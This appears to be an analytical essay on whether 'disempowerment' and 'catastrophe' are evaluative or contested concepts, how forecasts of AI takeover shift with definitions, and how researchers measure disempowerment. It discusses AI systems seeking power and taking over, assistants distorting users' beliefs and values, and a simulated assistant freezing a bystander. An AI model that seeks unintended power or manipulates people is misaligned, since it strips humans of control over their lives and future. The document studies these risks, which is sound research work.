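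Väyrynen's evidence about "lewd" favours the second explanation. Someone who thought AI systems were humanity's rightful successors might not want to say either that humanity had been disempowered or that it hadn't, since both suggest that humans ought to be in charge. But the economist's reaction to the comfortable case favours the first explanation. If the evaluation were only implied, she could say "disempowered, but perfectly all right", yet she insists that the word doesn't apply. On balance, the evaluation is probably only implied, though confidence should be low because all three verdicts depend on how a few sentences sound, and a survey of ordinary speakers could overturn them.

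The test gives clearer results for Bales's narrower terms. "Humanity was disenfranchised, and it was in no way bad" is consistent on his definition, while "The systems dominated us, and their power was entirely legitimate" contradicts his definition of domination. (Ordinary English is looser, since a tennis player can dominate a match and deserve the applause.)

Bales mostly avoids judging how bad disempowerment would be, but he says in a footnote that "avoiding thick concepts would be needlessly constraining" when discussing it. This is reasonable for his purposes, because without a word like "illegitimate" he would have to put the coach and the slaveholder in the same category, and he would miss much of what people fear about AI takeover. But someone writing a forecasting question may need to avoid thick concepts. If the question is whether AI systems will dominate humanity by 2075, somebody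 has to decide whether the systems' power is legitimate before anyone can score the answers.

### Gallie's conditions

Even if "disempowered" turned out to be purely descriptive, the economist and the political scientist might still disagree about which losses of power count most. Gallie illustrates this kind of dispute with an imaginary sport that resembles skittles. Some teams concentrate on bowling fast, others on bowling straight, and others on swerve or spin. There are no points or judges. The champions are whichever team plays best, and each team's supporters say that their own team does.

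No general principle could determine whether the fast team has played better than the accurate one. But all the teams learned the game by imitating the same earlier players, whose style combined speed, direction and other qualities. Gallie thinks the teams are therefore competing for a single title, and that their supporters aren't just using "champions" to mean different things.

He derives seven conditions from this example. The table applies them to the disempowerment of humanity.

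| Gallie's condition | Does "disempowerment" meet it? |
|---|---|
| The concept credits someone with a valued achievement | No, because it names a loss |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, if the achievement is having power: private choice, wealth, votes, and the ability to reverse decisions |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes: the economist puts private choice first, the political scientist collective decisions |
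| Changing circumstances can alter what counts as the achievement, in ways nobody can predict | Yes: few people in 1900 would have listed the ability to switch off a computer |
| Each side knows that others contest its use, and has some grasp of their criteria | Sometimes: the two observers do, but someone answering a survey may not |
| All the uses derive from an exemplar whose authority every side accepts | Doubtful |
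| Continued competition between the uses plausibly helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved | Unclear |

The mismatch in the top row is more than a technicality, because the parties don't agree on which achievement is lost in disempowerment. If they agreed that it was self-government, their dispute would resemble the one over democracy, which is among Gallie's own examples. But the economist doesn't accept this, because she values people's power over their own lives. Gallie thinks it is always fair to ask the parties to such a dispute whether they are talking about the same achievement, because if they aren't, they have only confused two concepts that share a name.

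Gallie's test for this is the exemplar, and "disempowerment" has some trouble meeting it. Humans have never handed their civilisation over to machines, so there is no original case that everybody can try to follow or avoid. The best candidate may be a tradition of struggles against slavery, colonial rule and the exclusion of women from politics. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, interprets Gallie's disputes as contests over who owns a historical tradition. The economist could claim to be the true heir of the abolitionists, because they freed people from the whip and let them keep their wages. The political scientist could reply that freed slaves also fought to vote and hold office, which the economist leaves out.

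This makes the argument look like the disputes Gallie described. But many people who write about AI risk draw on a different comparison. Leonard Dung explains disempowerment through the position of chimpanzees, whose fate depends on human goals. He isn't claiming to continue the abolitionists' tradition, and chimpanzees never governed a civilisation that was taken from them. Some participants in the debate may therefore have inherited the word from a political tradition, while others are using it for a biological analogy.

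These concepts may still count as essentially contested even if they fit Gallie's conditions loosely. He admits that none of his own examples meets all seven perfectly, and that art has several independent traditions instead of a single exemplar. He also warns that competition over a concept may do too much harm or frustrate the activity that the concept is supposed to encourage. Arguments about disempowerment might help people work out which powers they want to keep. But if the arguments delayed any agreement on limits until nobody could reverse AI control, they would have contributed to the loss of those powers.

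"Disempowerment" therefore looks ambiguous and partly contested. Bales's distinctions remove much of the ambiguity, because both observers can agree that humanity in the comfortable case is disenfranchised but not incapacitated. They may still disagree about which of these losses should be called "disempowerment", and whether that loss matters more. "Catastrophe" fits Gallie's account less well, since it does not name an achievement or derive from an exemplar that its users are trying to live up to.

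### Is power itself essentially contested?

The political theorist Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that "power" is essentially contested. If he is right, "disempowerment", which means a loss of power, presumably is too. Lukes argued that rival theories of power share the basic idea that one party exercises power over another by affecting them in a way that goes against their interests. But people with different moral and political views disagree about what is in someone's interests. Some count only what people say they want, while others also include what people would want if they could choose more freely. Lukes concluded that "power" is unavoidably evaluative and that no neutral observer could settle disputes over it.

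One of Lukes's main examples came from Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in American cities. In Gary, Indiana, which depended on US Steel, pollution stayed off the political agenda for years, although the company did very little to keep it off. If residents didn't complain, someone who looks only at the wants people express will find no conflict and no exercise of power. Lukes thought that people have an interest in not being poisoned, whether or not they complain, and that the company was powerful partly because its influence prevented complaints.

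The comfortable case could have the same problem. Bales, citing Lukes, notes that AI systems might shape what humans believe and prefer, and so influence civilisation indirectly. He doesn't count this as disenfranchisement, but thinks it raises similar issues. Suppose humans still had binding votes in 2075, but AI systems had shaped their preferences so that they always voted for the outcomes the systems promoted. Judged by the votes, humans would be in charge, but whether they had power would depend partly on whether those preferences were really their own.

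Peter Morriss replied to Lukes in an essay, *The Essentially Uncontestable Concepts of Power* (1980), and later in a book, *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987). For Morriss, power is basically an ability to bring things about, which people can have without using. Saying that someone has an ability is no more a moral judgement than saying that a car can reach 120 miles an hour. He thinks people seem to disagree about the concept because they have different reasons for asking about power. A lobbyist wants to know whose support would help her, a judge wants to know who was responsible for a harm, and a critic of a society wants to know whether its members can satisfy their own wants. Once they say why they are asking, much of the dispute should disappear. Values influence which abilities people investigate, but they don't determine whether someone has those abilities.

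In the book's second edition (2005), Lukes conceded that he had been wrong to define power by harm to people's interests, since power over others can also benefit them. This weakens his earlier case by removing the most direct link between "power" and a moral judgement, but it doesn't settle which preferences are really people's own.

Morriss is convincing about particular abilities. Whether a parliament can stop a weapons programme in 2075 is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone values parliaments. Humanity's overall power is harder to judge. In the comfortable case, people have gained thousands of abilities, such as living past ninety in good health, and lost a few very large ones, such as the ability to set taxes. Judging whether human power has risen or fallen overall requires deciding how much each ability counts, and the economist and the political scientist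 will weigh them differently even if both accept Morriss's account of what an ability is.

### Contested without being evaluative

This argument about weights seems to show that "disempowered" is evaluative after all, and Gallie might have agreed. He thought that if a classification were purely factual, it would be absurd to insist on one way of ranking its parts without some special reason to do with evidence or method. It is not absurd when people are describing an achievement, because a particular ranking may persuade others of what is valuable. He therefore suspected that no purely factual concept would have the complexity and openness of an essentially contested one.

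Väyrynen argues that many concepts have several parts that people can rank differently, and are open in Gallie's sense, without being evaluative in meaning. "Painful" is one of Väyrynen's examples. Suppose a patient has mild pain all through Monday and short bursts of severe pain on Tuesday. Which day was more painful depends on how much weight to give intensity and duration. People can disagree about this even if they know exactly what the patient felt and when, and new circumstances may give them reasons to change the weights.

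Väyrynen finds the same structure in "money", which economists define as a medium of exchange, a unit of account and a store of value. People may disagree about whether something that performs only some of these functions is money. Biologists use several criteria to divide organisms into species, and they count coyotes and wolves as separate species even though the two can interbreed. Väyrynen concludes that this kind of contestability arises because the concepts have several dimensions, so we can't tell from it whether they are evaluative.

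Values can still influence how people set the weights. If a hospital is running short of painkillers, staff may have to decide whether a chronic ache is more painful than occasional agony. A doctor might give more weight to duration because chronic pain does more damage to patients' lives. That reason is evaluative, but it doesn't make "painful" an evaluative word. In the same way, the political scientist may give great weight to collective decisions because she cares about self-government, which is an evaluative reason for using "disempowered" as she does, even if the word itself isn't evaluative.

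Väyrynen also thinks people often settle such disputes by negotiation. If one cook calls a curry spicy and another says it isn't, they may be deciding how hot it needs to be to win a competition. Once they agree on a standard, they can add chillies to meet it. Forecasters could likewise agree to count humanity as disempowered if no human institution can overrule AI systems on military matters, and then collect evidence.

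People outside such an agreement don't have to accept it. If two people at a conference on international development agreed to call a country democratic although very few of its citizens could influence policy, others could reasonably object to their standard. The economist could likewise object to the forecasters' rule. She could accept their scoring but deny that it showed whether humanity was disempowered.

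### Finding a substitute for the word

Someone who wants evidence to settle a claim can look for a neutral description that covers the same cases as the evaluative term. This is most likely to work when the evaluation is implied by how the term is used rather than being part of its meaning, as seems true of "loss of control". A question writer can instead ask whether the operators could shut the system down within an hour, which removes the phrase's vagueness but no other part of its meaning. Political theorists such as Felix Oppenheim and Ian Carter have discussed how far political terms in general can be defined neutrally in this way.

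If the evaluation is part of the meaning but separable, there may or may not be a value-free description that covers the same cases. "German" covers exactly the same people as "Kraut", but "catastrophe" has no such substitute on the analysis given above. Without the evaluation, it means only "an event in which there is a loss of some kind", which includes trivial losses such as a dropped ice cream. To get a usable criterion, someone must specify which losses count and how large they have to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is controversial whether separability implies that a description with the same coverage exists, and Elstein and Hurka's analyses are designed to show that it doesn't. Separability is still useful because it shows where a value judgement is needed. A forecaster who asks about domination can use evidence to determine who can override whom, and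 ask a panel only whether that power is legitimate.

If description and evaluation are fused in a word, nobody can find a purely descriptive substitute by analysing its meaning. Researchers might conceivably discover one, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O, which nobody could have learned from the meaning of "water". Defenders of McDowell's argument often go further and deny that the things an evaluative word covers share any descriptive pattern. If they are right, a list of measurable signs of domination might match everyone's judgements about past societies and still fail for a society run by AI, since no earlier case would be a reliable guide. Judges who understood what people object to in domination would have to examine each new case.

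If these concepts are instead essentially contested, disputes about them should continue even after everyone has the facts. Gallie contrasts this with science, where most theories are eventually rejected decisively because scientists share methods for choosing between them. No comparable method could rule out either the economist's or the political scientist's use of "disempowered".

Gallie still thinks evidence has a use in these disputes. In his imaginary sport, a brilliant performance by the fast team may win over a wavering supporter of another team, and those who stay loyal may admit that it was impressive. Suppose researchers showed that the advice of human parliaments had not changed a single AI decision in thirty years. Someone who had only just sided with the economist might reasonably change her mind, and the economist herself ought to be a little less comfortable, but the finding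 wouldn't end the debate.

A long dispute is also weak evidence that a concept is essentially contested. Andrew Mason's *On explaining political disagreement* (1990) defends the notion of essential contestedness against several criticisms but denies that it helps explain why political disputes are so hard to resolve. Väyrynen suggests that the depth of a dispute depends largely on what is at stake. People who share an office may argue for weeks about whether it is cold if one of them keeps falling ill. If governments attached sanctions to the word "disempowerment", companies and regulators would have strong reasons to fight over it even if its meaning were clear.

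Gallie hoped that people who recognised a concept as essentially contested would take their opponents' uses more seriously, as a permanent source of useful criticism. He also saw a danger that they would give up on persuasion, decide to "cut the cackle", and force their own use on everybody else. Legislators drafting a bill and forecasters writing a question still have to choose one use of the contested word. They can at least publish the uses they rejected, so that people who would have chosen differently know what the result does not settle.

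## How far do forecasts move when the definition changes?

Changing the definition moves a forecast more when the disputed outcomes are more likely. Suppose the economist and the political scientist agree that there is a 10% chance of a world in 2075 that both would call disempowered, and a further 2% chance of the comfortable case. The economist will forecast 10% and the political scientist 12%, and few readers will notice the difference. If they both gave the comfortable case a 40% chance instead, the forecasts would be 10% and 50%, and they would seem to disagree deeply about what AI will do.

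Several published forecasts help show how much estimates change with the definition. Most date from 2021 to 2023, when AI systems were much weaker than they are now, so they are better evidence about the effect of definitions than about the current size of the risk.

### Twenty per cent against 0.12%

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the earlier tournament, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were "concerned" AI safety researchers and generalists, whom the institute expected to give more than 10%. For eight weeks they read each other's arguments, debated on a forum and in video calls, and revised their forecasts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg,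 Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Those figures are probabilities that AI will cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which the institute defined as either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". In an unrecoverable collapse, either the world's annual output stays below $1 trillion (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years, starting before 2100. World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so meeting the output threshold requires a fall of about 99%.

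Participants didn't always see at first what the definition covered. One sceptic raised their forecast from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly because they noticed that a collapse this century would count even if the last people died in 2220. They later lowered it to 0.2%, partly because they worked out that such a small economy implied the deaths of about 85% of the population. New information about AI also contributed to both changes.

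The Forecasting Research Institute had first wanted a definition closer to Ord's. In the online discussion of its summary, it explained that it had interviewed experts but struggled to find satisfying resolution criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia", and especially for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Its advisers on the concerned side thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of what worried them. The institute dropped the parts of the definition that most obviously required a value judgement because it couldn't find a good way to score them.

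### A quarter of the expected catastrophes

One commenter in that discussion objected that the definition captured only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He didn't see why a takeover would normally shrink the economy or leave so few people alive. He expected enormous economic growth, and thought whoever was in power would probably keep some humans around.

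He described several takeovers that the institute's definition would miss. In one, AI systems kill hundreds of millions of people or more and leave the survivors a tiny fraction of the available resources, though still enough to support a large population. In another, AI systems win legal rights, compete peacefully in the economy and gain nearly all the wealth and power. He counted both as existential catastrophes because humanity would have lost control of its long-run future. But he acknowledged that people might disagree about how bad the peaceful takeover would be, since everyone alive at the time could still live a full life with reasonable resources.

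Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 40% chance that AI systems permanently take over, and that a quarter of those takeovers would end in extinction or collapse. One uses the institute's definition, which counts only that quarter, and reports 10%. The other counts every permanent takeover and reports 40%. They would make the same bets on every observable event, but a newspaper could present the first as a moderate and the second as an alarmist.

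Identical numbers can be just as misleading. Two people might both report 20% when one means extinction or collapse and the other means any takeover. If both accept the commenter's ratio, the first would put the chance of a takeover at 80%, and the second would put the chance of extinction or collapse at 5%. The first would therefore consider each outcome four times as likely as the second would.

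A ratio of four is impossible for anyone whose narrower forecast is above 25%. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers in which humans don't immediately die out, for example because the AI preserves some people to trade with distant aliens. This participant put a 10% probability on such takeovers, so a definition that counted them would raise the forecast back to 65%, an increase of less than a fifth.

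The commenter's ratio is also far too small to explain the disagreement between the two groups. Multiplying the sceptics' 0.12% by four gives 0.48%, and the concerned group's 20% is still about forty times higher. This comparison favours the view that the dispute is about words, because it widens the definition only for the sceptics.

The earlier tournament gives a cleaner comparison, because the same people forecast two outcomes over the same period. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe this century (a tenth of humanity dead within five years) and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The forecast for catastrophe was therefore four times the forecast for extinction among the experts, and between five and six times among the superforecasters. Both definitions count deaths, so changing the definition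 can greatly change a forecast even when nobody has to judge what makes a future good.

### Adding misery and a thousand years

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the 22 participants about less extreme outcomes. At one participant's suggestion, they surveyed everyone about a group of six, which they described as bad:

- human extinction, through deliberate misuse of AI, through an AI system's own intentions, or by accident (three separate outcomes);
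- a fall in the human population to below half its 2023 level;
- very low well-being, caused either by people misusing AI or by AI systems without human direction (two more outcomes).

"Very low well-being" meant that people in the median country rated their lives below 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The median country at the time was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

The table gives the two groups' median forecasts for increasingly broad questions. The last two columns and the thousand-year totals are calculated from the published medians.

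| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
| Death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

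Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that disagreement shrank when they asked about a wider range of outcomes and a longer period. The ratios support this, but the gap in percentage points grew from 20 to 27 when they broadened the question without extending the period. A government deciding whether to treat AI risk as negligible may care most about the ratio, because 0.12% and 7.6% could lead to very different policies, while someone betting a fixed sum at even odds would care more about the percentage points.

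The broader definition multiplied the sceptics' median forecast by about 63 and the concerned group's by less than two. Most of the sceptics' increase came from low well-being. They gave a 4% chance of low well-being caused by misuse and a 2.5% chance of low well-being caused by AI acting without human direction, while their three median forecasts for extinction add up to less than 0.1%. The concerned group gave a 12% chance of extinction that an AI system causes intentionally, and only 3% in total for the two kinds of low well-being. So even where the groups' overall figures were fairly close, they reflected very different disasters.

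Extending the period to a thousand years brought the totals closer again, but this reflected when each group expected the danger and had little to do with what either thought was bad. The concerned group expected nearly all of the danger before 2100 and added only 4 percentage points for the following nine centuries. The sceptics added 12 points for the twenty-second century and 20 for the period after that. They could have held the same values as the concerned group and expected AI to develop more slowly.

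The six outcomes also leave out disempowerment. In the comfortable case, the population hasn't collapsed and people would presumably rate their lives highly. If the median country's score was above 8, this world would fall into the category that the report summarises as powerful AI being developed and everything going fine. The concerned group's median forecast for that category was 38%, and the sceptics' was 13.5%. The political scientist would want to know how many of those worlds still had human governments, but the forecasters weren't asked about that.

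Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants when, if ever, they would agree that AI had displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and had at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said "never". The researchers note that participants wouldn't necessarily see this as a bad outcome. The critic of their main definition asked whether this question included a world in which humans defer to AI advisers who actually act in their interests. The institute agreed that it did, and called the question highly imperfect.

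The 405-year gap is still informative. The question doesn't ask whether displacement would be welcome, so different values can't directly explain the gap, although participants may have understood "primary force" differently. Much of the disagreement between the groups seems to be about how quickly AI will become powerful, and evidence can help settle that.

### Several versions of one survey question

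*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a larger survey that included disempowerment in the question. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

Whether the comfortable case counts depends heavily on the word "similarly". The case is as permanent as extinction, but the economist considers it far less severe, so she would leave it out. The political scientist might include it, or might think that losing self-government is terrible but still not comparable to everyone dying. The answers don't show how respondents understood the phrase.

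AI Impacts put three versions of the question to different respondents. All three used the same words for the outcome.

| Version of the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause the outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

The last result is odd. The median was twice as high for losing control of AI systems as for AI advances in general, but loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome, so nobody could consistently think it more likely than all of them together. The wording may have made a particular story more vivid. The difference may also be partly an effect of rounding, since people tend to answer 5% or 10% and seldom 7%, and the mean rose by only about a fifth. Either way, the description of the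 outcome hadn't changed, so this wasn't an effect of how people defined disempowerment.

IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes another comparison from the survey. Between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment above 10%. A different question asked how good or bad "high-level machine intelligence" would be for humans, and 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example. A difference this small could arise because the second question was about a particular level of AI, or because it asked for an overall assessment of its effects, so it doesn't show that some respondents expect a disempowerment they wouldn't call extremely bad.

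Who answers matters more than any of these changes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked an audience at Harvard University an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. The median was about ten times as high as in the AI Impacts survey, although the wording was close to the original apart from an added parenthesis about AI development continuing "unimpeded". The paper suggests several reasons, including that people chose to attend, that they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and that AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys.

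To isolate the effect of values, researchers would have to describe a set of possible futures in detail, ask each respondent how likely each one is, and ask which ones count as a catastrophe or as disempowerment. If two respondents gave every future the same probability but their totals for catastrophe differed, they would disagree only about how to apply the word. AI Impacts asked for a single number, which combines the judgement of what is likely with the judgement of what counts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about separate futures, but it decided which ones were bad instead of asking respondents.

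### A separate probability for the value judgement

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith came closer to separating them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he drafted in 2021 for the funder Open Philanthropy, he divided the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
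| It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
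| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first five steps of Carlsmith's argument are mostly about what will happen, while the sixth is about whether the result would destroy most of the value of humanity's future. If a reader accepts his first five probabilities but gives the sixth step 50%, the total falls from 5.1% to 2.7%. Giving it 100% raises the total only to 5.4%. The total is zero for a reader who thinks that human disempowerment is never a catastrophe.

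The report's reviewers gave overall estimates ranging from far below 0.01% to more than 75%, and differences over that step could not account for most of this variation. A reviewer who agreed with Carlsmith on everything except the sixth step would have to assign that step a probability below 0.2% to get a total of 0.01%, and could not get a total above 5.4% even by assigning it 100%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

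The way a question is asked can also affect a forecast more than the value judgement does. One sceptic in the 2023 collaboration gave a figure of 0.2% when asked directly, but got about a hundredth of that by answering a series of questions based on Carlsmith's steps. The participant thought the two sets of questions had the same intent despite their different wording, and said the direct figure was higher partly because of caution about such a distant future and a dislike of forecasting zero.

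Even the 95% reflects predictions as well as values. To choose a number for the sixth step, people have to estimate what disempowered worlds would be like and decide which of them are catastrophes. Suppose the economist and the political scientist both accept the numbers for the first five steps and think that half of the resulting worlds would be comfortable. The economist gives the sixth step 50% because she doesn't count the comfortable worlds as catastrophes. The political scientist, who does count them, gives it 100%. Their totals are 2.7% and 5.4%, and in this example the whole difference comes from values.

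But the economist might well agree with Carlsmith's 95%. It applies to worlds where AI systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage while seeking power that nobody meant to give them, and she could reasonably expect few of those worlds to become comfortable. His argument doesn't apply if people gradually and willingly hand power to AI systems that behave as intended, because there is no unintended power-seeking. The 95% is therefore very little evidence of how Carlsmith would judge a comfortable world that came about by consent.

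### Takeover, mass death and a ruined future

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped to develop the training method behind ChatGPT, avoided giving a single figure. People often asked him for his probability of a really bad outcome from AI, and in a 2023 post, *My Views on "Doom"*, he answered several versions of the question separately:

- He put the chance that humans build AI systems that take over at 22%.
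- He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, of which 11 points came from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars.
- He put the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within the same ten years at 46%.

The 46% combines the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death from other causes, and 15% for other ways of ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. Christiano thus counted every takeover as a ruined future, although by his figures most people would survive in about half of them. Someone who shared his expectations but didn't consider a takeover a disaster if most people survived would subtract 11 points and report 35%. Someone who also excluded the other 15 points would report 20%, which is Christiano's total for mass death.

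Readers can make these adjustments because Christiano published the parts of his estimate as well as the total. People who quote him tend to leave out the parts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists him at 46% among estimates of "extinction risk", although it warns that definitions of "doom" vary. It also describes AI Impacts' mean of 14.4% as a risk of extinction, although the question included disempowerment. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which takes its list from Wikipedia, gives Christiano 50% and describes the figures as probabilities of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI. He may have said 50% elsewhere, but the figure in his 2023 post that best matches that description is the 11% chance that a takeover kills most people.

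## Can disempowerment be measured without deciding what matters?

Forecasts of disempowerment would be easier to compare if researchers could measure people's power directly, as statisticians measure income. Several groups have begun to try, by rating real conversations with AI systems, defining power mathematically, or proposing statistics on how much humans still earn, decide and create. Outsiders can check the resulting numbers, but whoever designs such a measure has to make value judgements.

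### Rating conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic, or her actions don't fit her values. If she is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, an assistant might wrongly convince her that the land is degraded scrub, pressure her into caring less about nature than she really does, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

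For privacy reasons, the researchers could only analyse single conversations, which seldom reveal what someone really values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" on separate scales for beliefs, value judgements and actions. For example, the potential for distorted beliefs is severe if the assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. The potential for distorted value judgements is severe if the user systematically leaves moral questions to the assistant.

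Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%). Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, and found them for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, but never for value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice may not come back to tell the assistant.

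More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a model that rated everything "mild" would fail only on the severe cases. The screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept. But even perfect agreement would show only that the model applies the rating scheme as people do, not that the scheme identifies disempowerment.

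Applying the word "inauthentic" requires someone to decide which of a person's attitudes are really hers, which partly brings back the value judgement that the measure was meant to replace. The definition still does not favour any particular values, since pressuring someone to care more about forests is as disempowering as pressuring her to care less. Suppose a man asks an assistant whether to disown his gay son and, after an hour's conversation, decides against it. If he cares most about his family, the assistant helped him to see that, but if he cares most about obeying his church, it talked him out of his own values, and he may not know which he cares about more.

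Sharma and colleagues hold that each person must discover their own values. Someone who thinks moral truth comes from scripture or from elders would disagree, and might see nothing inauthentic in adopting an authority's judgement. The researchers accept that deference is not disempowering in itself, citing children who defer to their parents. Yet they give the highest rating for disempowerment potential to a user who tells the assistant that she trusts only its ethical guidance.

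Regret provides some evidence about authenticity. Some users sent messages the assistant had written and later told the assistant "it wasn't me". But people also regret messages that were entirely their own, and someone whose values have changed under the assistant's influence may regret nothing. Approval is no better a guide. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that what users like in the short term may conflict with their long-term empowerment, but also that people may simply have a strong desire to defer.

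Other value judgements are easier to overlook. The screening model removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because the researchers think an assistant should not empower such users. They also say that losing the ability to navigate by the stars is not disempowering for someone who has GPS, since people don't need that skill to perceive the world accurately or act on their values. Most people would probably agree with both judgements, though a sailor who had spent his life learning to navigate by the stars might disagree with the second.

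In the comfortable case, people would probably score well on this measure, because they know AI systems are in charge and can form their own values and act on them in private life. Sharma and colleagues think that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation, and say that the gradual loss of human influence over society could happen with or without situational disempowerment. So a rate of zero would not reassure the political scientist.

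### Counting possible futures

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called "empowerment" that doesn't require anyone to know what people value. It measures how much an agent's actions influence its future states. Suppose a woman stands in a hall with eight doors, each of which leads to a different room. If she is equally likely to choose any door, an observer who sees which room she ends up in gains log₂ 8, or 3, bits of information about her choice. If every door leads to the same room, or to a random one, the observer learns nothing about her choice and her empowerment is zero.

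Formally, empowerment is the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and later states. Mutual information here is how much knowing the action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the later state. The definition is value-free, but it gives the same weight to every difference between states that the researcher chooses to record. A shopper who can choose from 64 brands of toothpaste therefore has 6 bits of empowerment, while a general who can choose between war and peace has 1.

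In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) used a version of this measure to study how an AI assistant affects people it isn't trying to help. They simulated 400 five-by-five grids, each containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to help the user, either by maximising the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal and serving it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

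The trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on its abilities and training. Both extremes occurred when it could move any box and freeze the bystander for three time steps. An assistant that served the user's inferred goal reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96% of those worlds, apparently because it treated the bystander as interference and froze them. The rate was 27% for an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment.

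These results depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In one world, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box where it is. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment by omission, presumably because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. If the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, the bystander would have lost nothing. People disagree about whether failing to free someone wrongs them in the same way as locking them up, and a researcher who chooses a baseline has to take a side.

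### What a person can still guarantee

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models how an AI system that can only talk could still reduce a person's power, even if people are free to ignore it. In the model, a person follows the AI's advice a fraction ε of the time and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. After each message, ε becomes (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε), where η is how strongly the message encourages reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. For example, a driver who asks for directions might gradually stop checking them, and after a year be unable to find the route alone.

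Oberman sets four conditions for measuring power in this situation:

- The measure must not depend on assumptions about which goals are likely, because the person already has goals of her own.
- It must reflect the ability to change outcomes, and not how good the available outcomes already happen to be.
- It must be zero if the advice has no effect, and must equal the power of an AI that acts directly if the person always complies.
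- It must allow subtraction, so that a single number can express how much less the person attains than she originally could have.

He rejects Klyubin's empowerment because it fails the last condition. He also measures human power and AI power differently. The human's power is the best result she can guarantee whatever the AI tells her. The AI's power is how far it can move the world from the course it would have taken without the AI. He uses two measures because people want to know what they can still secure for themselves and how much of a threat the AI could be. He therefore thinks an ability to destroy things should count as power for the AI. If he used one measure for both, he might credit the AI with the human's resourcefulness, or miss a message that changes nothing yet but closes off her options.

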